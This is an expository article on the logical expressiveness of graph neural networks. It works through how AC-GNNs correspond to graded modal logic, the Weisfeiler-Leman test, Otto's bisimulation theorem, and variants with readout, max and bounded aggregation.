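# The logical expressiveness of graph neural networks on plain and relational graphs

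## Networks and formulas as two ways to label the nodes of a graph

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph, meaning a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them, and makes a prediction for each node or for the whole graph. Chemists use GNNs to predict a molecule's toxicity from its atoms and bonds. Other common uses include recommender systems, traffic navigation and the completion of knowledge graphs, which are databases that store each fact as a labelled edge between two things. Training on examples sets the network's numerical parameters, but the network's design determines which functions it can compute under any choice of parameters. This range of functions is called the network's expressiveness.

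A formula such as "x is red and has a blue neighbour" is true at some nodes of a graph and false at others, and a network can likewise output yes or no at each node. So one can measure the expressiveness of a network design by asking which formulas its networks can reproduce. Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020) posed this question in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* and answered it for the most common design. Limited expressiveness is not necessarily a drawback. Kostylev remarks in *Foundations of Graph Neural Networks (A Logician's View)* that a less expressive network has more prior knowledge built into its architecture, which it does not have to learn from examples.

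### Graphs, classifiers and networks

In the basic setting, a graph has finitely many nodes, its edges have no direction, no edge joins a node to itself, and every node has one colour from a fixed finite list. An example is the graph G, a chain of five nodes a–b–c–d–e in which a, c and d are red and b and e are blue.

A node classifier is a single function that assigns true or false to every node of every graph, of any size. Its output may not depend on the names of the nodes, so the letters a to e are only there for the reader. Formulas and GNNs both meet these conditions, so it makes sense to compare them.

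The design that Barceló and colleagues study is the aggregate-combine GNN, or AC-GNN. It has a fixed number L of layers. Each node v starts with a vector h₀(v) that encodes its colour, for instance (1,0) for red and (0,1) for blue. Layer i then computes a new vector for every node:

hᵢ(v) = COMᵢ( hᵢ₋₁(v), AGGᵢ( hᵢ₋₁(u) for all neighbours u of v ) )

The aggregation function AGGᵢ turns the neighbours' vectors into one vector. Its input is a multiset, an unordered collection in which repetitions count, so two red neighbours are a different input from one. The combination function COMᵢ merges the result with the node's own vector. After the last layer, a classification function maps each node's vector to true or false. A network is homogeneous if all its layers use the same aggregation and combination functions.

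Nothing in this definition is specifically neural, since AGG and COM can be any functions at all. In a *simple* AC-GNN the aggregation is a sum, and the layer has the form

hᵢ(v) = f( hᵢ₋₁(v)·Cᵢ + (sum of hᵢ₋₁(u) over the neighbours u of v)·Aᵢ + bᵢ )

where the matrices Cᵢ and Aᵢ and the vector bᵢ hold the parameters and f is a non-linear function that acts on each entry separately. Barceló and colleagues allow any of the usual choices for f. For their main construction they pick the truncated ReLU, σ(z) = min(max(z, 0), 1), which turns everything below 0 into 0 and everything above 1 into 1.

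One such layer on G can mark the nodes that have at least two red neighbours. Let Cᵢ copy the two colour entries, and let a third entry take the value σ(r − 1), where r is the number of red neighbours. At b, whose neighbours a and c are both red, the new entry is σ(2 − 1) = 1. At c, d and e, which have one red neighbour each, it is σ(0) = 0, and at a, which has none, it is σ(−1) = 0. A node with five red neighbours would get σ(4) = 1, because σ truncates its input to keep the entry at either 0 or 1.

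Information in an AC-GNN moves one edge per layer, so after L layers a node's vector depends only on nodes at distance L or less. No number of layers carries information between disconnected parts of a graph. A global readout removes that limit. In an aggregate-combine-readout GNN, or ACR-GNN, COMᵢ has a third input, an aggregation over all nodes of the graph. In the simple version this is again a sum, with its own parameter matrix Rᵢ. On G the first readout is (3,2), for three red nodes and two blue ones, and every node has access to it. In the literature, "readout" also refers to the final step that turns all node vectors into one output for the whole graph, whereas an ACR-GNN performs a readout inside each layer.

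### Formulas with one free variable

In first-order logic (FO) over graphs, variables range over nodes. The atomic formulas are colour predicates such as Red(x), the edge predicate E(x,y), which means "there is an edge between x and y", and the equality x = y. Larger formulas combine these using "not", "and", and the quantifiers ∃ ("there exists") and ∀ ("for all"). A variable is free if no quantifier binds it. A formula with exactly one free variable is true or false at each node, so it is a node classifier, which Barceló and colleagues call a logical classifier.

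On G, the red nodes that are not adjacent to some node with two red neighbours are the solutions of

Red(x) and ∃y ( not E(x,y) and ∃z ∃w ( E(y,z) and E(y,w) and z ≠ w and Red(z) and Red(w) ) )

Only b has two red neighbours. The formula is false at the red nodes a and c because they are adjacent to b, and it is true only at d.

This formula uses four variables, but z and w are there only to count to two. Counting quantifiers express such counts directly. For a positive whole number N, ∃≥N y means "there are at least N different nodes y such that". These quantifiers add no power to FO, which can express the same condition with N ordinary variables and some inequalities, but they save variables. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2021) gives the example "every node has at least d neighbours", which takes two variables for any d with counting quantifiers and at least d + 1 without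 them.

The saving matters because limiting the number of variables is a standard way of cutting FO down to size. C2 is the logic of all formulas that use at most two variables, x and y, with counting quantifiers allowed. A formula may bind the same variable again further in; Cai, Fürer and Immerman (1992), in *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification*, compare this to the reuse of variables in a computer program. With a name for the inner part, the example becomes

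Hub(x) := ∃≥2 y ( E(x,y) and Red(y) )

Far(x) := Red(x) and ∃y ( not E(x,y) and Hub(y) )

Written out in full, Hub(y) is ∃≥2 x ( E(y,x) and Red(x) ), which uses only two variables, x and y. Without counting quantifiers, expressing the same property takes three variables.

Hub and Far differ in which nodes their quantifiers range over, and most of what follows depends on this difference. In Hub, the quantifier ranges only over the neighbours of x, because the condition E(x,y), called a guard, stands directly inside it. In Far, it ranges over nodes that are not neighbours of x, which may be anywhere in the graph.

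Graded modal logic (GML) is the part of C2 in which every quantifier has a guard. Its formulas are

- Col(x), for any colour Col
- not φ(x), and φ(x) and ψ(x), for GML formulas φ and ψ
- ∃≥N y ( E(x,y) and φ(y) ), for a GML formula φ and a positive whole number N

The meaning follows the same steps. A node v satisfies Col(x) if it has that colour, "not" and "and" work as expected, and v satisfies the last kind of formula if at least N of its neighbours satisfy φ. The rest is shorthand: "all neighbours satisfy φ", for example, means that there is not even one neighbour that satisfies "not φ". Formulas can nest, as in

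Near(x) := Red(x) and ∃y ( E(x,y) and Hub(y) )

which is true at the red nodes that have a hub next to them. On G these are a and c. Researchers in knowledge representation have long used GML under another name, the description logic ALCQ, and the web ontology language OWL 2 rests on it.

GML with global counting is more expressive than GML but less expressive than C2. It adds to GML the quantifier "at least N nodes anywhere in the graph satisfy φ". On G, for example, "at least one node somewhere is a hub" is true at all five nodes. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga, 2025) gives "x has exactly k non-neighbours" as a property that C2 can express and GML with global counting cannot. The global quantifier counts over all nodes and cannot exclude the neighbours of x.

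### The Weisfeiler-Leman test

The Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) test, a procedure from 1968, connects networks and formulas. It is a quick check of whether two graphs could be isomorphic, that is, the same up to the names of the nodes. It starts with the given colours and recolours every node in rounds. In each round, two nodes get the same new colour exactly when they had the same old colour and their neighbours had the same multiset of old colours. The rounds stop when no group of equally coloured nodes splits any further, which takes fewer rounds than the graph has nodes. If two graphs end up with different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are not isomorphic. If the numbers agree for every colour, the graphs may or may not be isomorphic.

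On G, with numbers as the new colours, two rounds go like this:

| Node | Start | Neighbours' colours | After round 1 | Neighbours' colours | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | red | blue | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| b | blue | red, red | 2 | 1, 3 | 6 |
| c | red | blue, red | 3 | 2, 3 | 7 |
| d | red | red, blue | 3 | 3, 4 | 8 |
| e | blue | red | 4 | 3 | 9 |

After one round c and d still share a colour, since both are red with one red and one blue neighbour. In round 2 they get different colours, because the blue neighbour of c has two red neighbours and the blue neighbour of d has one. All five nodes now have different colours, and the test stops. The formula Near also distinguishes c from d, since it is true at c and false at d, and its quantifiers are nested two deep. Grohe shows that, in general, two nodes have the same colour after t rounds exactly when they satisfy the same GML formulas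 with quantifiers nested at most t deep.

Although the test is simple, Cai and colleagues recall that it identifies almost all graphs. It fails when all the nodes look alike locally. Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, give the example of a graph made up of a triangle and a separate cycle of four nodes, all of one colour. Each node has two neighbours of that colour, so no round gives any two nodes different colours.

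A round of the test works like a layer of an AC-GNN, but with colours in place of vectors. Morris and colleagues and, independently, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, made this correspondence precise. Half of their result is that an AC-GNN never separates two nodes that the test leaves with the same colour. The proof goes layer by layer. If two nodes have equal vectors, and their neighbours have equal multisets of vectors, then AGG and COM get the same inputs at both nodes and return the same output. So in the graph of the triangle and the four-cycle, every AC-GNN gives the same answer at all seven nodes, although the FO formula ∃y ∃z ( E(x,y) and E(y,z) and E(z,x) ) holds only at the three nodes of the triangle.

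Conversely, suitable AC-GNNs separate everything the test separates. Their aggregation has to give different results for different multisets, and a sum can do this if the colours have the right codes. Suppose the colours 1 to 4 after the first round on G have the codes 1, 10, 100 and 1000. The neighbours of c add up to 10 + 100 = 110 and those of d to 100 + 1000 = 1100, and the decimal digits give the number of neighbours of each colour. But ten neighbours with the code 1 give the same sum as one neighbour with the code 10. With a larger base, the same problem occurs at a larger number of neighbours, so in the version of the proof that Grohe presents, the base depends on the size n of the largest graph. The resulting network matches the test on all graphs with up to n nodes, and larger graphs need another network.

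For two nodes of the same graph, the WL test gives them the same colour in every round if and only if no C2 formula is true at one and false at the other. This follows from earlier work by Cai and colleagues, who proved a more general match between logics with k variables and a version of the test that colours groups of k − 1 nodes. For nodes of different graphs, Grohe points out, the test matches GML instead. For example, if all nodes in a cycle of five and a cycle of six start with the same colour, they all have the same WL colour in every round, but the C2 formula "there are at least six nodes" is true only in the second cycle.

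### Separating nodes and capturing formulas

AC-GNNs separate the same nodes as WL and C2, but they do not capture all C2 formulas, because capturing a formula requires more than separating nodes. In the definition of Barceló and colleagues, a network captures a formula if the two agree on every node of every graph. This is uniform expressiveness, since a single network must match the formula on graphs of any size. Distinguishing power, the notion behind the results of Morris, Xu and their colleagues, is a weaker requirement. For each pair of nodes that needs separating, some network of the class must separate them, but the network may differ from pair to pair.

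Barceló and colleagues illustrate the gap with a classifier that is true at every node if the graph has an isolated node, one without neighbours, and false at every node otherwise. It is a C2 formula:

Iso(x) := x = x and ∃y not ∃x E(y,x)

The part x = x is always true and only provides the free variable. Within any one graph, Iso has the same value at every node, so it never separates two nodes that the WL test gives the same label. The results on distinguishing power therefore don't rule out an AC-GNN that captures Iso.

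Adding a sixth node f, red and without edges, to G changes Iso from false to true at a. But a's neighbours, their neighbours and so on stay the same, so any AC-GNN computes the same vector for a in both graphs and gives the wrong answer in one of them. This would be true even if the number of layers could grow with the number of edges, because f adds no edges. With a readout, two layers are enough. The first marks each node with σ(1 − its number of neighbours), which is 1 at f and 0 elsewhere, and the second adds up the marks over the whole graph and applies σ. The result at every node is 1 in the larger graph and 0 in G.

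Part of the problem with Iso is that the link to C2 holds only within one graph. Replacing C2 with GML, which matches the WL test across graphs as well, does not fully solve the problem. Kostylev's example is the classifier "some path leads from x to a blue node". If the test never separates two nodes, either both have such a path or neither does. For any two nodes that differ in this respect, some AC-GNN with enough layers separates them. But no single AC-GNN captures the classifier, because the nearest blue node may be L + 1 steps away, out of reach of a network with L layers.

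A network can agree with a formula on a given graph, or on a thousand graphs, without capturing it. On G, the C2 formula Far and the GML formula "Red(x) and not Near(x)" are both true only at d, so a network that captures the GML formula also labels every node of G correctly for Far. The two formulas differ on the graph made of two copies of G with no edge between them. Each copy of a now has a hub in the other copy to which it is not adjacent, so Far becomes true at a, while the GML formula stays false. An AC-GNN gives a the same vector in both graphs, so no AC-GNN captures Far.

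Networks can also label nodes in ways that no formula of these logics can. For example, Grohe notes that a GNN with sum aggregation can check whether a node has twice as many neighbours of one colour as of another, which GML cannot express. Barceló and colleagues therefore consider only classifiers that some FO formula defines, and among these AC-GNNs capture exactly the ones that GML can express. ACR-GNNs capture every C2 formula. Whether they also capture FO formulas outside C2 was an open problem until *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (2025) showed that they capture some.

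## Sum aggregation over neighbours: exactly graded modal logic

Barceló and colleagues' main theorem is that an AC-GNN captures an FO node classifier if and only if the classifier is equivalent to a GML formula. They prove the "if" direction by constructing, for every GML formula, a network that uses sums and the truncated ReLU. The "only if" direction holds for any aggregation and combination functions.

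In the description logic ALCQ, the classifier "x is red and has at least two blue neighbours" is the concept Red ⊓ ≥2 edge.Blue. A concept is a class of things, and ≥2 edge.Blue is the class of things with edges to at least two blue things. The Q stands for restrictions like this one, which combine a number with a condition on what to count. With one symmetric relation, then, the FO classifiers that AC-GNNs capture are exactly the ones that ALCQ concepts define.

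### From a formula to a network

Let φ₁, …, φₘ be the subformulas of a GML formula φ, ordered so that every formula comes after its own parts and φₘ is φ. The network gives each node a vector with m entries, where entry j should end up as 1 if φⱼ is true at the node and 0 if it is false. Initially, entry j is 1 if φⱼ is the node's colour and 0 otherwise. Every layer is the same simple layer, with the truncated ReLU σ, the matrices C and A, and the vector b. Cₖⱼ is the weight of the node's old entry k in its new entry j, and Aₖⱼ is the weight of the sum of its neighbours' old entries k. The form of φⱼ determines column j of the matrices, and any number the table leaves out is 0.

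| φⱼ | Non-zero numbers | New entry j |
|---|---|---|
| Col(x) | Cⱼⱼ = 1 | σ(own entry j) |
| not φₖ(x) | Cₖⱼ = −1, bⱼ = 1 | σ(1 − own entry k) |
| φᵢ(x) and φₖ(x) | Cᵢⱼ = Cₖⱼ = 1, bⱼ = −1 | σ(own entry i + own entry k − 1) |
| ∃≥N y ( E(x,y) and φₖ(y) ) | Aₖⱼ = 1, bⱼ = 1 − N | σ(sum of the neighbours' entries k + 1 − N) |

Each row is correct provided that the entries it uses are correct. For "and", the sum inside σ is 1 if both parts are true and 0 or −1 otherwise. For the quantifier, the neighbours' entries add up to the number of neighbours that satisfy φₖ, and the new entry is computed as for "at least two red neighbours" in the previous section, with N in place of 2.

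The formula "Red(x) and at least two blue neighbours" has four subformulas: φ₁ is Red(x), φ₂ is Blue(x), φ₃ is ∃≥2 y ( E(x,y) and Blue(y) ), and φ₄ is φ₁ and φ₃. The non-zero numbers are C₁₁ = C₂₂ = C₁₄ = C₃₄ = 1, A₂₃ = 1 and b₃ = b₄ = −1. If B is the number of a node's blue neighbours, one layer turns its vector (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) into

( σ(h₁), σ(h₂), σ(B − 1), σ(h₁ + h₃ − 1) )

Here is what happens at three red nodes with one, two and three blue neighbours:

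| Blue neighbours | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |

In layer 1 the third entry is σ(0) = 0, σ(1) = 1 and σ(2) = 1 at the three nodes respectively. In layer 2 the last entry is σ(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 at the first node and σ(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 at the other two. Further layers change nothing. The classification function returns the last entry, which is 1 exactly at the nodes with two and three blue neighbours.

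The truncation at 1 is necessary here. With the ordinary ReLU, which only replaces negative numbers by 0, a *blue* node with three blue neighbours would get 2 in its third entry and 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 in its last, so the network would wrongly label it true. Since σ(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), a ReLU network can avoid this error by keeping the two terms in separate entries and subtracting them in the next layer.

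Not every non-linear function allows such a repair. *The logic of rational graph neural networks* (2023) proves that some GML formulas cannot be expressed by any network whose non-linear function is a quotient of two polynomials, even if the output only has to stay within a fixed error, smaller than ½, of the correct truth value. Some of these formulas contain no negation. The difficulty is that a non-constant quotient of polynomials cannot equal 1 at every count from N upwards, so it leaves small errors, and the next layer may sum the errors of any number of neighbours.

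### How many layers the formula needs

Barceló and colleagues give two different layer counts. The main text uses the formula's quantifier depth (how deeply its quantifiers are nested), while the appendix, which has the proof, uses the number of subformulas. These are one and four for the example above, but the table shows that the correct number is two. After one layer, the node with two blue neighbours still has 0 in its last entry.

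The number of layers needed depends on how deeply the whole formula is nested, counting "not" and "and" as well as the quantifiers. Colours have height 0, and any other formula has a height one greater than that of its highest part. For a formula φⱼ of height h, new entry j depends only on the old entries for its immediate parts, so if those are correct from layer h − 1 on, entry j is correct from layer h on. The appendix's count is therefore sufficient but larger than necessary, because a formula of height h has at least h + 1 subformulas. For example, the condition that a node has at least one neighbour of each of eight colours has 23 subformulas, made up of 8 colour formulas, 8 quantified formulas and 7 uses of "and". Its height is 4 if the "and"s join the eight conditions in pairs, then join the pairs, and so on, but 8 if they add one condition at a time.

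If COM can be any function, the right number of layers is the quantifier depth, which is 1 in both versions. One layer can then compute all the "not" and "and" steps between two quantifiers, and only the quantifiers require aggregating over the neighbours again. A simple layer applies σ only once and cannot do this in general.

Height belongs to a way of writing a classifier and not to the classifier itself. *Is uniform expressivity too restrictive?* (2024) makes the point with φ and "φ and φ", which are true at the same nodes although the second is deeper. (This formula also needs a small correction to the table above. Both weights for "and" fall in the same place of the matrix, so the number there has to be 2.)

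An entry may well be wrong before its turn. On the chain G from the previous section, with a, c and d red and b and e blue, b is the only hub (a node with at least two red neighbours). After layer 1, the entry for "not Hub" is 1 at all five nodes, including b, because layer 1 computes it from the initial Hub entries, which are all 0. Layer 2 corrects it to 0 at b. For Near, the formula "Red(x) and some neighbour is a hub", layer 1 finds the hub b, layer 2 marks its neighbours a and c, and layer 3 checks that they are red.

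### The tree that a network cannot tell from the graph

The other half of the theorem starts from an arbitrary AC-GNN with L layers. Its proof uses a construction from modal logic called unravelling. The unravelling of a graph at node v to depth L is a tree with one node for every walk of at most L steps that starts at v, including walks that turn back. The root is the walk of length 0, the children of a walk are the walks that extend it by one step, and each walk has the colour of the node where it ends. In G, the unravelling at a to depth 2 has a root a with one child b, which has two children, a copy of a and a copy of c.

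Unravelling removes cycles. In a graph made of a disjoint triangle and four-cycle, all of one colour, every node has two neighbours, so the unravelling from any node to depth 2 has a root, two children and four grandchildren. The unravellings of a triangle node and a four-cycle node are the same at every depth.

Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026), in *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes*, direct the tree's edges away from the root, so each copy aggregates only over its children. An L-layer network then computes the same vector at v in the graph and at the root of the tree. The proof goes layer by layer, like the one for the WL test. After i layers, a copy of node u at depth d has the same vector as u if d + i ≤ L, because the copy's children correspond one to one to the neighbours of u. The root has depth 0, so its vector matches that of v after all L layers. Likewise, a GML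 formula of quantifier depth L has the same value at v and at the root.

The equality depends on the direction of the edges. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) states it for undirected trees, where it fails because a copy counts its parent twice, once as the parent and once as the child that represents stepping back to it. In the tree of a above, the copy of b would have three red neighbours, while b has two. A two-layer network for "some neighbour has at least three red neighbours" would therefore give different answers at a and at the root.

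Barceló and colleagues avoid the problem because they need only the fact that two nodes with the same unravelling at every depth get the same answer from every AC-GNN. This follows from the link with the WL test, since two nodes have the same WL colour after L rounds exactly when their unravellings to depth L are the same.

### Graded bisimulation and Otto's theorem

The missing piece is a statement about formulas: if an FO classifier cannot tell apart nodes with the same unravellings, it must be a GML formula in disguise. Otto (2019), in *Graded modal logic and counting bisimulation*, proves this, using a relation between nodes instead of trees. A relation Z between the nodes of two graphs is a graded bisimulation if it links at least one pair and every linked pair u, u′ meets these conditions:

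- u and u′ have the same colour.
- For any k different neighbours of u there are k different neighbours of u′ such that Z links them in pairs.
- The same holds with u and u′ exchanged.

Two nodes are graded bisimilar if some graded bisimulation links them. For example, linking every node of the triangle with every node of the four-cycle gives a graded bisimulation, since all the nodes have the same colour and each has two neighbours. A red node with exactly two blue neighbours and a red node with exactly three are not graded bisimilar, because the two sets of blue neighbours cannot be matched one-to-one. For finite graphs, two nodes are graded bisimilar exactly when their unravellings agree at every depth.

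Otto also describes the relation as a game between two players. The first player picks a finite set of neighbours of one of the two nodes, and the second player must answer with an equally large set of neighbours of the other. The first player then chooses a node from the answer, the second player chooses a partner for it from the original set, and the game continues from this new pair. The second player loses if the colours of the pair differ or if she has no move. Two nodes are graded bisimilar if she can always avoid losing. If the game is limited to ℓ rounds and sets of at most c nodes, she can avoid losing exactly when the two nodes satisfy the same GML formulas with quantifier depth at most ℓ and thresholds N at most c.

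Otto proved that, on finite graphs, an FO formula φ(x) has the same value at any two graded bisimilar nodes if and only if it is equivalent to a GML formula. In 2000, Maarten de Rijke had proved the version that includes infinite graphs and left the finite one open. Neither version follows from the other. On finite graphs, the formula has to agree on fewer pairs of nodes, so more formulas might meet the condition.

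One direction is easy, because GML formulas never separate graded bisimilar nodes. For the other direction, let φ(x) be an FO formula of quantifier depth q that never separates such nodes, and let ℓ = 2^q − 1. Otto unravels a graph around a node w to depth ℓ + 1 and connects the leaves of the resulting tree to copies of the original graph. The new graph is finite and looks like a tree near its copy of w. This copy is graded bisimilar to the original w, so φ has the same value at both.

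He then shows that in such a graph φ depends only on the nodes within distance ℓ of w. To do this, he adds several separate copies of the graph and of the part within distance ℓ of w. The copies do not change the value of φ at w, since graded bisimulation depends only on w's own component. With the copies present, a formula with q nested quantifiers has the same value at w whether or not w's component continues beyond distance ℓ. Finally, on trees of depth ℓ, a formula of quantifier depth q can count children only up to some bound c that depends on q and ℓ. Therefore φ has the same value at any two nodes that satisfy the same GML formulas with quantifier depth at most ℓ and thresholds at most c.

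With a finite number of colours there are, up to equivalence, only finitely many such GML formulas. Nodes therefore fall into finitely many types, each described by a single GML formula. The disjunction of the formulas for the types where φ is true is equivalent to φ, so it is the GML formula needed for the theorem.

For example, with the colours red and blue, ℓ = 1 and c = 2, the type of a node consists of its colour, the number of its red neighbours and the number of its blue neighbours, with each number recorded as 0, 1 or "2 or more". This gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 types. The formula "Red(x) and at least two blue neighbours" is the "or" of the three types in which the node is red and has two or more blue neighbours, one for each possible number of red neighbours.

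The proof does not give a practical construction, however. At ℓ = 2, a type consists of a colour and one of the three numbers for each of the 18 types that a neighbour can have. This gives 2 × 3¹⁸, or about 775 million, combinations, though not all of them can occur in an undirected graph. In plain FO, the example formula has quantifier depth 2, for which Otto's ℓ is already 3.

The theorem about networks now follows. Suppose an AC-GNN captures an FO classifier α. Any two graded bisimilar nodes have the same unravellings, so the network gives them the same answer, and α therefore has the same value at both. By Otto's theorem, α is equivalent to a GML formula. Otto's graphs are directed and their nodes may have several colours or none, whereas here the graphs are undirected and each node has one colour. Barceló and colleagues state that his proof carries over despite these differences, but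 they do not write out the adapted version.

The argument uses only the fact that AGG and COM return equal outputs for equal inputs, so they need not even be computable. Grohe also allows arbitrary functions, and he proves the underlying induction for two nodes that may lie in different graphs, as needed here. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats*, note that for any set of whole numbers, even an undecidable one, a single layer can test whether the number of a node's neighbours belongs to it. Such a network can compute classifiers that no FO formula expresses, but any FO classifier it captures is in GML.

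### Two classifiers out of reach

To show directly that some C2 formula is beyond AC-GNNs, Barceló and colleagues use the classifier

Red(x) and ∃y Green(y)

which is true at the red nodes of every graph that has a green node somewhere. Suppose an AC-GNN with L layers captures it. Let v₀, v₁, …, v_{L+1} be a chain of L + 2 red nodes. The formula is false at v₀, so the network's answer there is false. Now recolour the last node green. The formula becomes true at v₀, but after L layers the new colour has only got as far as v₁, so the network's answer at v₀ is still false.

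Letting the number of layers grow with the size of the graph does not help, for the same reason as with the classifier Iso in the previous section. The second example of Barceló and colleagues has two nodes, a red node v and a green node u, with no edge between them. The formula is true at v but becomes false there if u turns red. Since v has no neighbours in either graph, it gets the same vectors in both. The two graphs have the same number of nodes and edges, so the network runs for the same number of layers on both.

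No AC-GNN captures "x lies on a triangle", as the graph of the triangle and the four-cycle showed, even though information about all three nodes of a triangle reaches x in one layer. Distance is not the only obstacle, because a network with L layers can use only the depth-L tree of a node, which contains less information than the part of the graph within L steps of that node.

### The assumptions behind the match

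The theorem covers only classifiers that FO can define, but an AC-GNN can also compute properties that FO cannot define, such as whether the number of neighbours is even. Ahvonen and colleagues remove this restriction by proving that networks with a fixed number of layers and exact real numbers express the same classifiers as possibly infinite "or"s of GML formulas with a common bound on their quantifier depth. For example, "an even number of neighbours" is the infinite "or" of "exactly 0", "exactly 2", "exactly 4" and so on. They also show that the original theorem still holds when monadic second-order logic (MSO) replaces FO. MSO extends FO with quantifiers over sets of nodes, so it can define, for example, whether a path leads from x to a green node. The theorem carries over because any classifier that both an MSO formula and a fixed-depth network express is already definable in FO.

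Another approach replaces the background logic with a condition on the network's behaviour. In *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, Wałęga and Cuenca Grau consider networks whose answer never changes from true to false when the graph gains nodes, edges or labels. They show that any L-layer network of this kind, whatever functions it uses, is equivalent to a GML formula without "not" and with quantifier depth at most L. Among the trees of height at most L that the network labels true, only finitely many are minimal, and all the others contain one of these. A GML formula describes each minimal tree, and the "or" of these formulas is equivalent to the network. For "at least two blue neighbours", the only minimal tree is a root with two blue children. The result does not cover "an even number of neighbours", since one more neighbour can turn true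 into false.

The result also assumes exact numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. With two decimal digits, adding ones works up to 99 + 1 = 100, but 100 + 1 = 101 needs three digits and rounds back to 100. The construction for "at least N neighbours" is then correct for N up to 100 but wrong for N = 101, where it would output σ(100 − 100) = 0 however many neighbours there are. Ahvonen and colleagues prove that every floating-point system has a bound beyond which additional copies of a number no longer change the sum.

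The order of addition also matters. With the same two digits, (1 + (−1)) + 0.01 is 0.01, but (1 + 0.01) + (−1) is 0, so a network that adds its neighbours' values in storage order could give different answers at two nodes that differ only in name. Ahvonen and colleagues rule this out by adding the numbers in increasing order. The match with GML then holds, provided the floating-point system can be chosen to suit the formula. It fails for any single fixed system, which would allow only finitely many different networks of a given vector length.

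### Repeated layers and node identifiers

A recurrent network applies the same layer repeatedly, with no fixed depth. In the version of Ahvonen and colleagues, a node counts as true if its vector ever enters a given set of accepting vectors. One number per node is enough to express "some path leads from x to a green node". It starts as 1 at green nodes and 0 elsewhere, and each round replaces it by σ(own number + sum of the neighbours' numbers). In the chain above, the 1 reaches v₀ in round L + 1. With floating-point numbers, these networks match the graded modal substitution calculus, a logic whose formulas are small programs of GML-like rules. The program for this example sets X to Green(x) at the start and then, in each round, to "some neighbour satisfies X". With real numbers, the networks match infinite "or"s of GML formulas, with no bound on the depth. Neither result needs a background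 logic, and for classifiers that MSO can define, the two kinds of network are equally expressive. However, a node must be accepted after finitely many rounds, so no such network captures "no path leads from x to a green node". If it accepted the nodes of an all-red triangle in round t, it would also accept the middle node of a long red chain whose green end is more than t steps away. These networks also cannot handle the two disconnected nodes, because repeated layers still send information only along edges.

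Node identifiers address the other obstacle, the loss of cycles in the unravelling. Real data often includes them, for example as coordinates of points in space. Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026), in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, give every node a different real number, its key, and admit only networks whose answer does not depend on the choice of keys. With sum aggregation and arbitrary combination functions, such networks express every classifier that depends only on the part of the graph within some fixed distance of x, including "x lies on a triangle". With continuous combination functions, and with a positive output read as true and any other as false, the triangle classifier is still impossible, but some others become possible. For example, suppose x has exactly one blue neighbour and its two-step walks end at exactly one blue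 node. These are the same node in a triangle with one blue corner and different nodes in a six-cycle with two opposite blue nodes, but the WL test cannot separate the two cases. A network with keys can squeeze the keys into the range from 0 to 1, sum those of the blue nodes it finds in each way, and output the absolute difference, which is 0 in the triangle and positive in the six-cycle. If a continuous network must instead give a negative output for false and may never output 0, keys add nothing. For sum networks with ReLU combination functions, with 0 again read as false, it is open whether keys help.

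## Max, mean and bounded aggregation: other logics

AC-GNNs capture no FO classifier outside GML, whatever their aggregation function, but the construction that captures all of GML uses sums. Many networks aggregate in other ways, which keep less information about the multiset of neighbours' vectors. The table compares four aggregation functions for three possible sets of neighbours of a node. Each number is the aggregated value of the blue entry, which is 1 for a blue neighbour and 0 for a red one. The capped sum adds only the two largest values.

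| Neighbours | Maximum | Mean | Capped sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one blue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| three blue | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| one blue, two red | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

### Maximum: modal logic

A max network takes the largest value in each entry of the neighbours' vectors. Consider a red node whose only neighbour is blue and another red node with exactly three blue neighbours, where the blue nodes have no other edges. In the first layer, both red nodes get the maximum (0,1), and each of the four blue nodes gets (1,0) from its one red neighbour. The two red nodes therefore still have equal vectors, as do the four blue nodes. The same argument applies to every further layer, so no max network captures "at least two blue neighbours".

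Modal logic (ML) is the fragment of GML in which the number N in "at least N neighbours satisfy φ" is always 1. It can express "some neighbour satisfies φ" and "all neighbours satisfy φ", but not that at least two neighbours satisfy φ. The corresponding description logic is ALC, which is ALCQ without number restrictions.

Max networks capture every ML formula. In the sum construction, the new entry for "at least N neighbours satisfy φ" is σ(sum + 1 − N). With N = 1 and the maximum in place of the sum, this entry is the maximum, which is 1 if some neighbour satisfies φ and 0 otherwise. The other entries do not depend on the neighbours, so they do not change. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (Schönherr and Lutz, 2025) also proves the converse, that every max network is equivalent to an ML formula, whatever its combination functions.

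The converse holds because a max network can produce only finitely many vectors. A layer's output depends on the node's own vector and the set of its neighbours' vectors. With two colours, nodes start with two possible vectors and four possible sets of neighbour vectors, so there are at most 2 × 4 = 8 vectors after the first layer and at most 8 × 2⁸ = 2,048 after the second. For each vector, an ML formula describes the nodes that get it, for example "red, with some blue neighbour and no red neighbour". Joining the formulas for all vectors that the network classifies as true with "or" gives a formula equivalent to the network.

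### Bounded aggregation: counting up to k

Cuenca Grau and colleagues extend this argument to networks that can count only up to a limit. They call an aggregation function k-bounded if copies of a vector beyond the k-th never change the result. The maximum is 1-bounded, or set-based, because it ignores repetitions. The function max-k-sum, which adds up the k largest values in each entry, is k-bounded. For the multiset of (3,2), (2,4) and (2,4), the maximum is (3,4), the max-2-sum is (5,8) and the ordinary sum is (7,10). Sum and mean are not k-bounded for any k.

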